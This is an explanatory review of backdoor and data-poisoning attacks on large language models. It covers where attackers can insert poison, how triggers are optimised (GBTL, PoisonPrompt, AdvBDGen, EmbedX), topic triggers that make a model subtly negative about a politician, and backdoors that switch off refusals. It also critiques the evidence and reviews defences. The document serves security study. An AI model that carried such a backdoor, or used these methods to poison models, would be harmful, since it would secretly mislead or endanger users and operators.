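# Backdoor attacks on large language models: the evidence that optimised attacks work, and the risk to users

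## How a language model can carry a backdoor

A large language model produces text by passing a prompt through billions of numerical weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the model, or in the text it reads before answering. The model behaves as its developers intended on ordinary input, but does what an attacker decided in advance when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger.

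Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace backdoor attacks to image classification in 2017, when researchers added digital stickers to images of stop signs in a training set and got a network to misread signs with the sticker. Early attacks on text used rare strings of letters as triggers. Triggers have since become harder to spot by eye. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list long templates, topics, cues in another language and numerical vectors inserted below the level of words. They recommend thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern, since many triggers are not strings.

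Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in data that a model learns from or retrieves. It is the usual way to make a backdoor, but an attacker who has a model's weights can instead edit them directly to add one, using very little data. Poisoned data can also cause harm without a trigger, for instance by weakening a model's refusals in general, which Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift.

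People often class three other attacks as backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse; the attacker searches for wording that works and does not alter the model. Prompt injection hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and exploits the model's general tendency to follow instructions. Malware in a model file is ordinary malicious code, which can run when someone loads the model, according to *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP. A scanner can look for that code, but a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers like any others, so a file that passes the scan may still contain one. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute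 NIST, also lists supply-chain attacks and prompt injection as separate categories for generative AI.

A backdoor can also act as a jailbreak. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, plant a secret word that switches off a model's refusals for any request. Because the attacker prepares the backdoor during training, they don't have to search for a jailbreak prompt later.

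### Where an attacker can get in

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in text that developers gather largely from the web. An attacker has to control some of that text, for example by publishing pages that a crawler will collect, but does not control the training itself. Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) leave pretraining out of *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of twelve attack methods, because they think attackers rarely have access to this stage. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) suggests the attack is more realistic than that, citing experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough across model sizes.

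Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. To plant a backdoor at this stage, an attacker needs to slip in some of the pairs. Organisations often crowdsource them or accept them from open-source contributors, and vetting them is hard. Li and colleagues find that the attack literature most commonly assumes this kind of access. An attacker can also work with even less access, as a customer of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, by uploading examples and seeing only the resulting model's output.

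Preference training has more steps. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing the secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at telling harmful answers from safe ones from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But getting the backdoor into the final language model took roughly 5% of the data, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The annotator cannot write or score the answers that the model generates during reinforcement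 learning, so the attack has to survive a stage that the attacker influences only through the prompts.

Fendley and colleagues repeat the concern that poisoning 5% of a large company's annotations may be impractical, though they also cite a later attack that succeeded with 1%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data can be enough to attack DPO, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme. This fits the explanation above, since DPO removes the stage that hindered the RLHF attack.

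Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor without changing the checker, by adding about 200 prompts to the training set, around 2% of it. According to the abstract, safety fell by an average of 73% when the trigger was present. In the results for individual models, which are easier to interpret, the share of harmful answers rose from between 9% and 25% in the original models to between about 60% and 76%.

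An attacker can also plant a backdoor without interfering with anyone else's training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train or edit a backdoor into it and upload the result under a plausible name. This requires full control over one copy of the weights and a victim who picks that copy. An adapter is even easier to share. In the common LoRA method, each large weight matrix *W* stays fixed, and the adapter adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adapter files are therefore small, and people share them freely. *The 'Sure' Trap* notes that a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even after a user merges it with harmless ones.

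The last place an attacker can plant a backdoor is the context, which is everything the model reads when it is used. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their prompt, so an attacker who controls some of those examples can pair a trigger with wrong answers. In ELBA-Bench, Liu and colleagues describe a clean model that answers a triggered question correctly when the question appears alone, but gives the attacker's answer when poisoned examples come first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a database and places them in the context, so the attacker has to get a document into the database. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) add in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* that the component that fetches the documents can also carry a backdoor, even if the database is untouched.

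Researchers disagree on whether to call these attacks backdoors. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training or fine-tuning, whereas ELBA-Bench and *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) include a class of attacks without fine-tuning. One argument for the narrower definition is that a planted document that misleads a model about one question, with no hidden condition attached, is hard to tell from prompt injection or plain misinformation. But poisoned examples do set up a rule with a trigger, even if the rule lasts only as long as the prompt.

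### The training objective

When the attacker trains the model, the task amounts to minimising a sum of two losses. A loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the output the trainer wants. ELBA-Bench writes the objective for attacks through fine-tuning as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x),\,y_c\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)$$

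where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. The first term covers clean examples: the model $f$ gets an ordinary input $x$ and should give the correct answer $y_c$. The second covers triggered ones, where $x\oplus\tau$ is the input with the trigger $\tau$ added and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts against ordinary performance.

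Zhao and colleagues give the same sum without $\lambda$. An attacker who only contributes data cannot set $\lambda$ directly, because somebody else runs the training, but the share of poisoned examples has the same effect. If a fraction $p$ of the examples carries the trigger, the average loss over the whole set is $(1-p)$ times the clean loss plus $p$ times the backdoor loss. Up to a constant factor, this is the formula above with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.01 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

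A small share of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, because learning from them usually does not conflict with learning from the clean ones. If the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, the model can learn to produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present without changing any of its clean answers. Large models have spare capacity for such a rule, and a 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the success of these attacks to this surplus of parameters and to the models' capacity to memorise unusual training examples. A common trigger works less well because it also appears in clean examples alongside their correct answers, so the training data pairs much the same input with two different outputs. Either the backdoor is then weak or ordinary performance suffers.

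The objective also explains why ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor. A benchmark consists of inputs like those in the first term, so it measures the behaviour the attacker preserved, and a trigger that is absent from the benchmark cannot affect the score. The reward models in Rando and Tramèr's experiments kept their accuracy on the clean test set even with 10% of the training data poisoned. However, Fendley and colleagues report that clean accuracy usually falls by 1 to 2% as the poisoning rate rises, though a developer with no untouched copy for comparison would struggle to recognise such a small drop as sabotage.

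### What the numbers measure

Surveys of these attacks define two basic rates, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, and ELBA-Bench adds a third, the false trigger rate. ASR is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. If it does so for 184 of 200, the ASR is 92%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly. If it answers 372 of 400 correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. The false trigger rate covers inputs that only resemble triggered ones, perhaps because they contain part of the trigger phrase. If 18 of 200 such inputs set off the backdoor, the false trigger rate is 9%.

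An attack success rate (ASR) means little without a baseline. On a task with two possible labels, if the attacker's label is correct for half the triggered inputs, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 50%. When the output is free text, somebody also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Fendley and colleagues use a success function that returns any value from 0 to 1, such as the score of a toxicity classifier, and define the ASR as its average over the triggered test inputs. With such a classifier, the ASR depends on the classifier as well as on the attack. The names of metrics also vary between papers. Guo and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for how safely a model behaves without the trigger, and report its accuracy on general benchmarks under another heading.

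The false trigger rate gets less attention than it should. If a backdoor activates on inputs that only resemble its trigger, users can set it off by accident and testers are more likely to find it. ELBA-Bench criticises earlier benchmarks for focusing mainly on attack success rate (ASR), which can be high even if the backdoor often activates without its trigger.

Fendley and colleagues fit the ASR and clean accuracy into a wider scheme, which they built from 65 published attacks. They describe an attack by four choices:

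- the poison set, meaning the examples the attacker picks to alter
- the trigger function, which alters them
- the poison behaviour, or what the model should do in response
- the deployment: whether the attacker hands over poisoned data or a poisoned model, and whether the inputs need altering at the time of use

Each of the first three can be concrete, such as a fixed string, or conceptual, such as a political topic, a writing style or an insulting tone. Besides success and clean performance, the scheme includes how much poison an attack needs, how well it evades detection, whether the labels on the poisoned examples look right to a human reader, and persistence. Persistence is the ASR measured again after someone has fine-tuned the model or applied a defence.

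The measures trade off against each other. In one attack that the review cites, poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with wrong labels was enough for a 90% attack success rate (ASR). With labels that a human would accept, the attacker needed to poison 1.5%, about ten times as much. A low poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how conspicuous the poisoned examples were.

### Three meanings of "optimised"

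Papers on backdoors use "optimised" and "learning-based" loosely, to describe at least three procedures. These differ in what the algorithm is allowed to change.

A trigger search keeps the weights fixed and varies the trigger to find the $\tau$ that gives the lowest loss on the attacker's target output. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The algorithm chooses candidate replacement words using gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the loss, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best. If a trigger already pushes the model in the desired direction, the attacker can get the same effect at a lower poisoning rate, according to the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues. These search methods come from jailbreak research, and jailbreaks are sometimes confused with backdoors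 as a result. Zhou and colleagues list Greedy Coordinate Gradient among backdoor techniques, although it finds strings that work on models nobody has poisoned. Such a string is a jailbreak, because a model has no hidden rule to trigger unless its weights or context have been poisoned.

To search for poison text, an attacker varies the wording of a document without changing the model or the retrieval system. The same wording must make the retrieval system fetch the document for the attacker's chosen question and make the model give the attacker's answer after reading it.

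In ordinary training on poisoned data, the attacker fixes the trigger and the examples, often by hand, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. All neural networks learn by minimising a loss, so the term "optimised attack" is informative only when an algorithm found the trigger or the poison text.

The ELBA-Bench paper says that current studies substantiate "the effectiveness of optimized learning paradigms" in backdoor attacks, with critical security implications for end users. Just before that sentence, it describes three attacks. The first trains a model on poisoned instruction data, which is ordinary training. The second inserts false reasoning steps into a prompt and, according to the paper, needs no fine-tuning or additional computing resources. Only the third, which plants documents in a RAG database, involves a search for effective poison. Each attack may work well, but together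 they are not evidence for a single method, and a high success rate for one is little evidence that the others work.

### Who supplies the trigger

Every ASR starts from inputs that already contain the trigger, because the researchers put it there. Outside the laboratory somebody else has to.

Sometimes the attacker is the one who types the trigger. With the universal jailbreak backdoor, the attacker types a secret word into the deployed model and gets answers that the operator meant to withhold. Other users will probably never type the word, so their conversations go on as before. The harm falls on the operator and on whoever the attacker uses those answers against.

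The trigger can also be in a document the model reads. This matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that run commands or send messages, because they read much that their users never see. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues reports that an agent's backdoor can respond to a trigger in the user's request, in what the agent observes or in its own reasoning steps. The attacker then needs a compromised agent and a way to get the right text in front of it.

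Users can also set off the backdoor themselves without knowing it. In what Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger, the attacker alters nothing at the time of use, and the model misbehaves on inputs that naturally belong to a chosen class. In one published attack, a model asked about a particular politician answers as though its prompt had told it to be negative. A date can also act as the trigger. Li and colleagues describe two attacks that are set off by something the user does to the model, so strictly speaking neither has a trigger in the input. In one, the published model behaves normally until the user quantises it, that is, rounds its weights to save memory. In the other, the bad behaviour emerges when the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data of their own. Researchers have so far shown this second attack only in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

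An attacker choosing a trigger must weigh reaching more users against the risk of detection. A string that nobody types won't affect benchmark scores, but it won't affect ordinary users either unless someone inserts it into their conversations. If the trigger is a topic that thousands of people ask about, they will activate the backdoor themselves, but they and any tester who raises the subject may notice that something is wrong.

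## Triggers found by optimisation

Attackers search for a trigger instead of picking one by hand mainly so that they need fewer poisoned examples. The search can also have other aims. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues lists one method that penalises triggers that change the meaning of a sentence, and another that takes candidate triggers from a language model trained to fill in missing words.

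### Why text is hard to search

An attacker can optimise an image by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, seeing how the loss changes, and repeating. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer. LLaMA2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion possible two-token triggers, and the attacker would have to test each one on many inputs.

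The usual shortcut goes through the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it does anything else. Embeddings are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. If the token in the trigger position has embedding $e$, replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(e')-\mathcal{L}(e)\;\approx\;(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

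The gradient is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can score the whole vocabulary quickly, with one multiplication per token. But the approximation is only good for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change, so the token with the best score may not give the lowest loss. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, therefore take the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position, run the model with each one and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. Later attacks use much the same two steps.

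### Gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, use this kind of search to attack supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They call their algorithm gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning (GBTL). Its objective is

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(\{I;\,x+\delta\}),\,y_T\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $I$ is an instruction such as a request to classify a review, $x$ is the text to classify, $\delta$ is the trigger added to the end of it, $\Delta$ is the set of possible triggers and $y_T$ is the answer the attacker wants. The algorithm works on a batch of texts at once, because a trigger fitted to one sentence may do nothing to the next.

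In each round, GBTL uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, picks a random subset of the shortlist, runs the model on the batch with each candidate and keeps the best. The random choice helps the search avoid getting stuck on a trigger that is better than similar triggers but not the best overall. After the search, the attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training examples, and the victim fine-tunes the model on these and the clean data.

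Qiang and colleagues assume a "grey-box" setting, in which the attacker can contribute training examples and query the victim's model for losses and gradients, but cannot control the training. This requires more access than the name suggests, because commercial model interfaces don't normally return gradients. In practice the attacker needs the weights of the victim's model or of a very similar one. That is realistic if the victim is fine-tuning an open-weight model, because the attacker can download the same starting model, but not if the attacker can only chat with a closed model.

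### What the experiment found

Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,000 examples for each task and poisoned 40 of them (1%). They used two sizes of LLaMA2 and two of Flan-T5, an older family from Google, and tested each model on 500 queries. The tasks were classifying sentiment in two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), sorting requests to a voice assistant into 18 domains (Massive), and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). They compared the learned trigger with several others, including the rare string "cf", which earlier researchers had picked by hand, and a word ChatGPT suggested when asked for one that would make sentiment models answer "positive".

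They measure the attacks on classification by a performance drop rate (PDR):

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{benign}}}$$

PDR is 1 minus the poisoned model's accuracy on queries with the trigger divided by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on clean data. On SST-2, the clean LLaMA2-7b got 99.2% of positive reviews and 96.5% of negative reviews right, an average of 97.85%. With the trigger present, the poisoned model got 100% of the positive reviews right but only 16.1% of the negative ones, an average of 58.05%. The PDR is therefore 1 − 58.05/97.85, or 40.7%.

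This result is stronger than it may look, because a model that answered "positive" to every review would still average 50% accuracy, for a PDR of only 48.9%. The PDR can go higher only if the model gets positive reviews wrong, which the attacker doesn't want. This happened with the larger Flan-T5 model, which had the highest PDR on SST-2, 54.6%, but got only 80.6% of positive reviews right with the trigger present. If all its mistakes on negative reviews were "positive", it gave the attacker's answer about 87% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of review. The same calculation gives 92% for LLaMA2-7b, whose PDR was 14 points lower. Attack success rate (ASR) would therefore have ranked LLaMA2-7b above Flan-T5.

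The following table gives the PDR, in percent, for three kinds of trigger in the experiments by Qiang and colleagues.

| Model | SST-2, learned | SST-2, "cf" | SST-2, ChatGPT's word | Massive, learned | Massive, "cf" | Massive, ChatGPT's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 40.7 | 47.3 | 19.9 | 82.1 | 57.9 | 85.6 |
| LLaMA2-13b | 47.2 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 81.3 | 55.7 | 82.1 |
| Flan-T5-3b | 47.6 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 65.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
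| Flan-T5-11b | 54.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 76.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |

In Qiang and colleagues' own figures for LLaMA2-7b, the hand-picked "cf" did better than their attack on SST-2 and on Rotten Tomatoes (44.8% against 34.8% on the latter), and ChatGPT's word did slightly better on Massive. These results contradict their claim that their attack produced the highest drops. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but there is certainly no sign that an attacker needed optimisation to plant a backdoor in this model.

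On Flan-T5, by contrast, "cf" and ChatGPT's word had almost no effect with the same 40 examples, while the learned trigger worked on both model sizes and all three classification datasets. Flan-T5's answers may have been harder to change because it had already learned many classification tasks from labelled examples, but the experiment doesn't test this. The search gave the attacker a trigger that worked reliably on models where an arbitrary word did not. It remains an open question whether a few hundred examples with "cf" would have worked as well. If so, that might be the easier option for an attacker who can supply that many.

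The table also doesn't show how an unpoisoned model would react to the learned trigger, because the clean models' scores come from queries without triggers. GBTL searches for a word that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer before any poisoning has taken place, so some of the measured drop could come from the word itself and not from a backdoor.

On clean queries, the poisoned models mostly performed as well as the clean ones. The exception was Flan-T5-3b on SST-2, whose accuracy on negative reviews fell from 94.5% to 88.9%. Qiang and colleagues nevertheless say the poisoned models behave completely normally without the trigger.

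The arithmetic test covered only LLaMA2, and a chart of the success rates shows the learned trigger well ahead of the alternatives. The clean models did poorly on this task, with 28% accuracy for the 7b model and 34% for the 13b. In one published example, the poisoned model works through a problem to the right number, then gives the answer as 0. Someone who read the working would notice the error, but a program that extracted only the final answer would miss it.

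Qiang and colleagues found that a trigger learned on SST-2 also worked on Rotten Tomatoes. Triggers learned on LLaMA2-7b also worked when used to poison LLaMA2-13b, where the PDR on SST-2 was higher than on the original model (47.2% against 40.7%). An attacker could therefore search on a small model and attack a larger one in the same family, which reduces the need for the victim model's gradients. However, they show transfer between models only within the LLaMA2 family, and the trigger "cf" worked on both LLaMA2 models without any search.

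All of these are the inventors' own comparisons, on models of at most 13 billion parameters.

### Defences against GBTL

Qiang and colleagues also tried to repair models that they had poisoned with 60 examples instead of 40. The simplest repair was to put two clean, correctly answered examples in the prompt before each query. On SST-2, this raised LLaMA2-13b's accuracy on triggered negative reviews from 0.9% to 92.1%. It helped LLaMA2-7b much less (from 10.9% to 42.1%) and barely helped Flan-T5.

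Further training on clean data worked better. Afterwards, all four models classified at least 95% of negative reviews correctly, although LLaMA2-7b overcorrected and its accuracy on positive reviews dropped to 86.1%. On Massive, accuracy recovered only partially, from 7.5–20% to 68–77%, compared with 91–93% for the clean models.

Qiang and colleagues also tested ONION, an existing filter that removes outlier words. It looks for words whose deletion lowers the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a second language model predicts the sentence. On Massive, ONION restored accuracy to between 85% and 92% on all four models, far better than retraining did, although Qiang and colleagues argue that their triggers raise perplexity only slightly and so get past such filters, particularly in sentiment tasks. On SST-2, ONION worked only for LLaMA2-13b. The two Flan-T5 models still misclassified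 about half the negative reviews, and LLaMA2-7b's accuracy fell to around 50% on both positive and negative reviews.

The gap between the two LLaMA2 models on SST-2 is odd. ONION edits the text without using the model under attack, and both models had the same trigger, so it should have removed the trigger equally often. Something other than how well ONION detects the trigger must have affected the results, and Qiang and colleagues don't explain what.

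A person might also detect the trigger more reliably than a filter based on perplexity scores. In the published examples, the trigger is an unrelated word at the end of a sentence. Finding 40 such sentences among 4,000 would be tedious, but the claim that the trigger blends into the text is truer for software filters than for readers.

### Optimising the poison instead of the trigger

In their 2020 attack, Wallace and colleagues search for training examples, although Qiang and colleagues describe it as a search for triggers. The attacker chooses an ordinary phrase as the trigger, such as the title of a film, and wants a sentiment model to classify any review containing it as positive. The attacker could simply add negative reviews of the film to the training data and label them positive, but a developer who noticed the strange behaviour could search the data for the title and delete those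 reviews. Wallace and colleagues therefore look for poisoned examples that have the same effect without containing any part of the phrase.

This is a harder optimisation problem than GBTL's, because the effect of a training example only appears after training:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\Big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}};\;\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}};\theta\big)\Big)$$

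In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains a model with weights $\theta$ on the clean and poisoned data together. The outer problem measures how well the resulting model gives the attacker's answer on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}$, a set of sentences that contain the trigger phrase. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate example. Wallace and colleagues instead simulate a single training step, then work out how changing each token in the poison would change the attacker's loss after that step. They start with sentences that contain the trigger phrase and replace tokens until none of the phrase is left.

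The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Wallace and colleagues computed gradients on several clean models they trained themselves, then tested the poison on new models with different random starting points. All the models had the same architecture, though, and the attacker also needs some knowledge of the victim's training data.

With 50 concealed examples in a training set of about 67,000, the attack succeeded on 49% of negative test sentences containing the film title. Plain examples, which mentioned the title, succeeded on 100%. Ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points. Optimisation therefore made the attack harder to trace but weaker, a reasonable trade for some attackers, although "optimised" usually suggests a stronger attack. The method did worse at text generation, where a small language model with 150 concealed examples in its training data wrote something negative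 about a named phone in nearly 20% of samples.

The poisoned examples were hard to find. When Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity, only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones were in the top 622. Ranking the examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the misclassified sentences worked better, but finding 42 still meant checking 1,555 examples, and the defender would already have to know the trigger phrase. Stopping training early weakened the attack but reduced the model's accuracy.

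For the people who use such a model, the choice of trigger phrase matters more than the search used to find it. If the trigger is a film title, people reviewing that film will write it themselves, whereas someone has to add GBTL's stray words to the text.

### Backdoored prompts

Companies can adapt a model to a task without changing its weights by training a short prompt for it. The prompt can consist of words (a hard prompt) or of vectors inserted alongside the embeddings (a soft prompt). *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) considers an attacker who trains and sells such prompts. The attacker controls the whole training process and has access to the model's gradients, but does not change the model.

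The attack optimises the prompt and the trigger together. At the lower level, the algorithm adjusts the prompt so that the model does the advertised task on clean inputs and gives the attacker's output on triggered ones. At the upper level, it uses gradients to shortlist trigger tokens and keeps the candidate with the highest attack success rate (ASR). Yao and colleagues choose target outputs that the model is already fairly likely to produce for the task, which makes the optimisation easier.

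Yao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set and report an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90% on six datasets with three models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7b. Soft prompts generally gave a higher ASR than hard ones. The backdoored prompts lost up to 10% of their accuracy, which the researchers call modest, though it might put off a buyer who compared prompts before paying. They note that the ASR stayed high even where a hard prompt performed its own task badly, but few people would buy such a prompt. They don't compare their learned triggers with hand-picked ones, so the high ASR shows that prompts can carry backdoors but not how much the search for triggers contributed to it.

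### A generator of triggers

A defender who suspects a fixed trigger can easily look for it, because the same words appear in every poisoned example. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids this repetition by training a language model to rewrite each prompt differently. The trigger is then a pattern that the rewritten prompts share, with no fixed wording.

Two other language models, called discriminators, try to tell rewritten prompts from originals. One is strong and the other weak. The generator learns to write prompts that score highly on

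$$S=\text{sim}(p',p)+\alpha\,D_{\text{strong}}(p')-\beta\,D_{\text{weak}}(p')$$

where $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ is the rewritten one, sim measures how close they are in meaning, and each $D$ is how well that discriminator detects the rewriting. (The published equation defines the last two terms as the discriminators' errors, which would reverse the signs, but this is the aim that Pathmanathan and colleagues describe.) If the strong model can detect the pattern, a victim model of similar ability can probably learn it as a trigger. If the weak model can't, the pattern is unlikely to be something obvious. When they left out the weak model, the generator fell back on inserting the same string every time.

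The attack poisons the data used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. The attacker rewrites some of the prompts and swaps which of the two answers is marked as better, without editing the answers or seeing the victim model's weights. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that poisoning 3% of the data is enough, which is about 2,250 of the 75,077 examples in their main training set. This is far more than GBTL's 40, but producing harmful answers that fit the question is harder than producing GBTL's fixed label. Training the generator takes six professional graphics cards.

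Pathmanathan and colleagues find success rates comparable to those of a constant trigger, and plot them on charts whose scale stops at around 60%. As with the concealed poison, the optimised triggers are harder to detect but no more effective. The generator also gives the attacker many alternative triggers. When the researchers sampled 100 rewrites of each test prompt, 40 to 60% worked as triggers on average, compared with 10 to 20% for a model that paraphrased prompts in an informal style. Finding some of the triggers and training the model to ignore them was much less effective than it was against a constant trigger.

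Pathmanathan and colleagues showed broader transfer than GBTL did. Triggers they created with Mistral 7B also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which come from different developers. An attacker therefore doesn't need the gradients of the victim's model, or even to know its model family. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal representations are disturbed, substantially weakened the varied, generated triggers, about as much as it weakened constant ones.

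### Triggers below the level of words

An attacker who controls the model can avoid the problem of discrete tokens by optimising an embedding directly. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack by a malicious provider that publishes a customised model. The provider freezes the model and adjusts a single vector by gradient descent until inserting it produces the target output, with a penalty that keeps the vector from standing out. The provider then trains the model to respond to the vector while otherwise behaving normally. Because users type words rather than vectors, the provider finally edits the embeddings of chosen words to lie close to the trigger vector. Any of those words, which can come from different languages, then activates the same backdoor.

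EmbedX had an attack success rate close to 100% across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a simple attack with a fixed word reached 95 to 100% on the same classification tasks. Adding another trigger word to EmbedX took less than a second, whereas retraining the model for the simple attack took between two and a half and ten minutes. Clean accuracy was also 2 to 13 points higher with EmbedX. With common words as triggers, its false trigger rate was 1%, compared with 18 to 86% for an attack modelled on earlier work. Yan and colleagues credit the low false trigger rate to their use of clean examples in training, not to the search for the vector.

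The paper also compares the optimised vector with a random one to test what optimisation adds. On a task with six emotion labels, the random vector had an ASR of 18.5% on one model and 32.5% on another, while the optimised vector reached 100% on both. On tasks with two labels, the random vector often had a high ASR, but clean accuracy fell sharply, in one case to 11.5%. This is good evidence that an attacker who uses vectors needs to optimise them, but not that optimised vectors work better than hand-picked words, because a real word already worked nearly every time.

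Yan and colleagues claim that the backdoor survives further fine-tuning. After training on 3,000 additional examples, the ASR was still 87%, but clean accuracy had dropped from 96% to 48%, and few people would keep using such a model. Li and colleagues say the attack's main limitation is that it requires altering the embedding layer, which someone with only API access cannot do. The provider that Yan and colleagues have in mind can alter it. However, being able to switch triggers quickly is less useful to that provider than it looks, because the edited embeddings are part of the model. A new trigger word would reach users of the provider's own service immediately, but not people who had already downloaded a copy.

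## Poisoned fine-tuning data and edited weights

An attacker who can slip examples into a fine-tuning dataset can choose a trigger by hand instead of searching for one. The trigger can be something a search over tokens would never return, such as a subject, a tone of voice or the length of a conversation. Users supply triggers like these in normal use. Someone with write access to the model file can edit the weights directly, without a poisoned dataset.

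### A topic as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, set out to make a model behave, whenever a chosen topic came up, as though the user had added an instruction that the user never wrote. They call the unwritten instruction a virtual prompt. If $X_t$ is the set of requests about the topic and $p$ is the virtual prompt, the backdoored model $M$ should follow the rule

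$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x\oplus p$ is the request with the virtual prompt attached. In their main example the topic is Joe Biden and the virtual prompt asks for a subtly more negative tone.

To make the poisoned data, the researchers had ChatGPT write varied requests about the topic and had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer them with the virtual prompt attached. They then removed the virtual prompt and kept only the requests and answers. The resulting examples are ordinary questions about one politician with rather hostile answers, and they contain no odd words or instructions to be negative. A model trained on them can predict those answers best by becoming hostile whenever he is the subject.

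The attack targeted Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. With 52 poisoned examples (0.1%), the share of negative answers to new questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 26 it rose to 26%, and with 520 it rose only to 44.5%.

The table gives the percentage of negative answers with 520 poisoned examples, next to several comparisons that Yan, Yadav and colleagues ran.

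| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Clean Alpaca, told in the prompt to be negative | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca with extra unslanted examples on the topic | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Alpaca with the virtual prompt applied to random requests | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca with the virtual prompt applied to requests on the topic | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
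| text-davinci-003, told in the prompt to be negative | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

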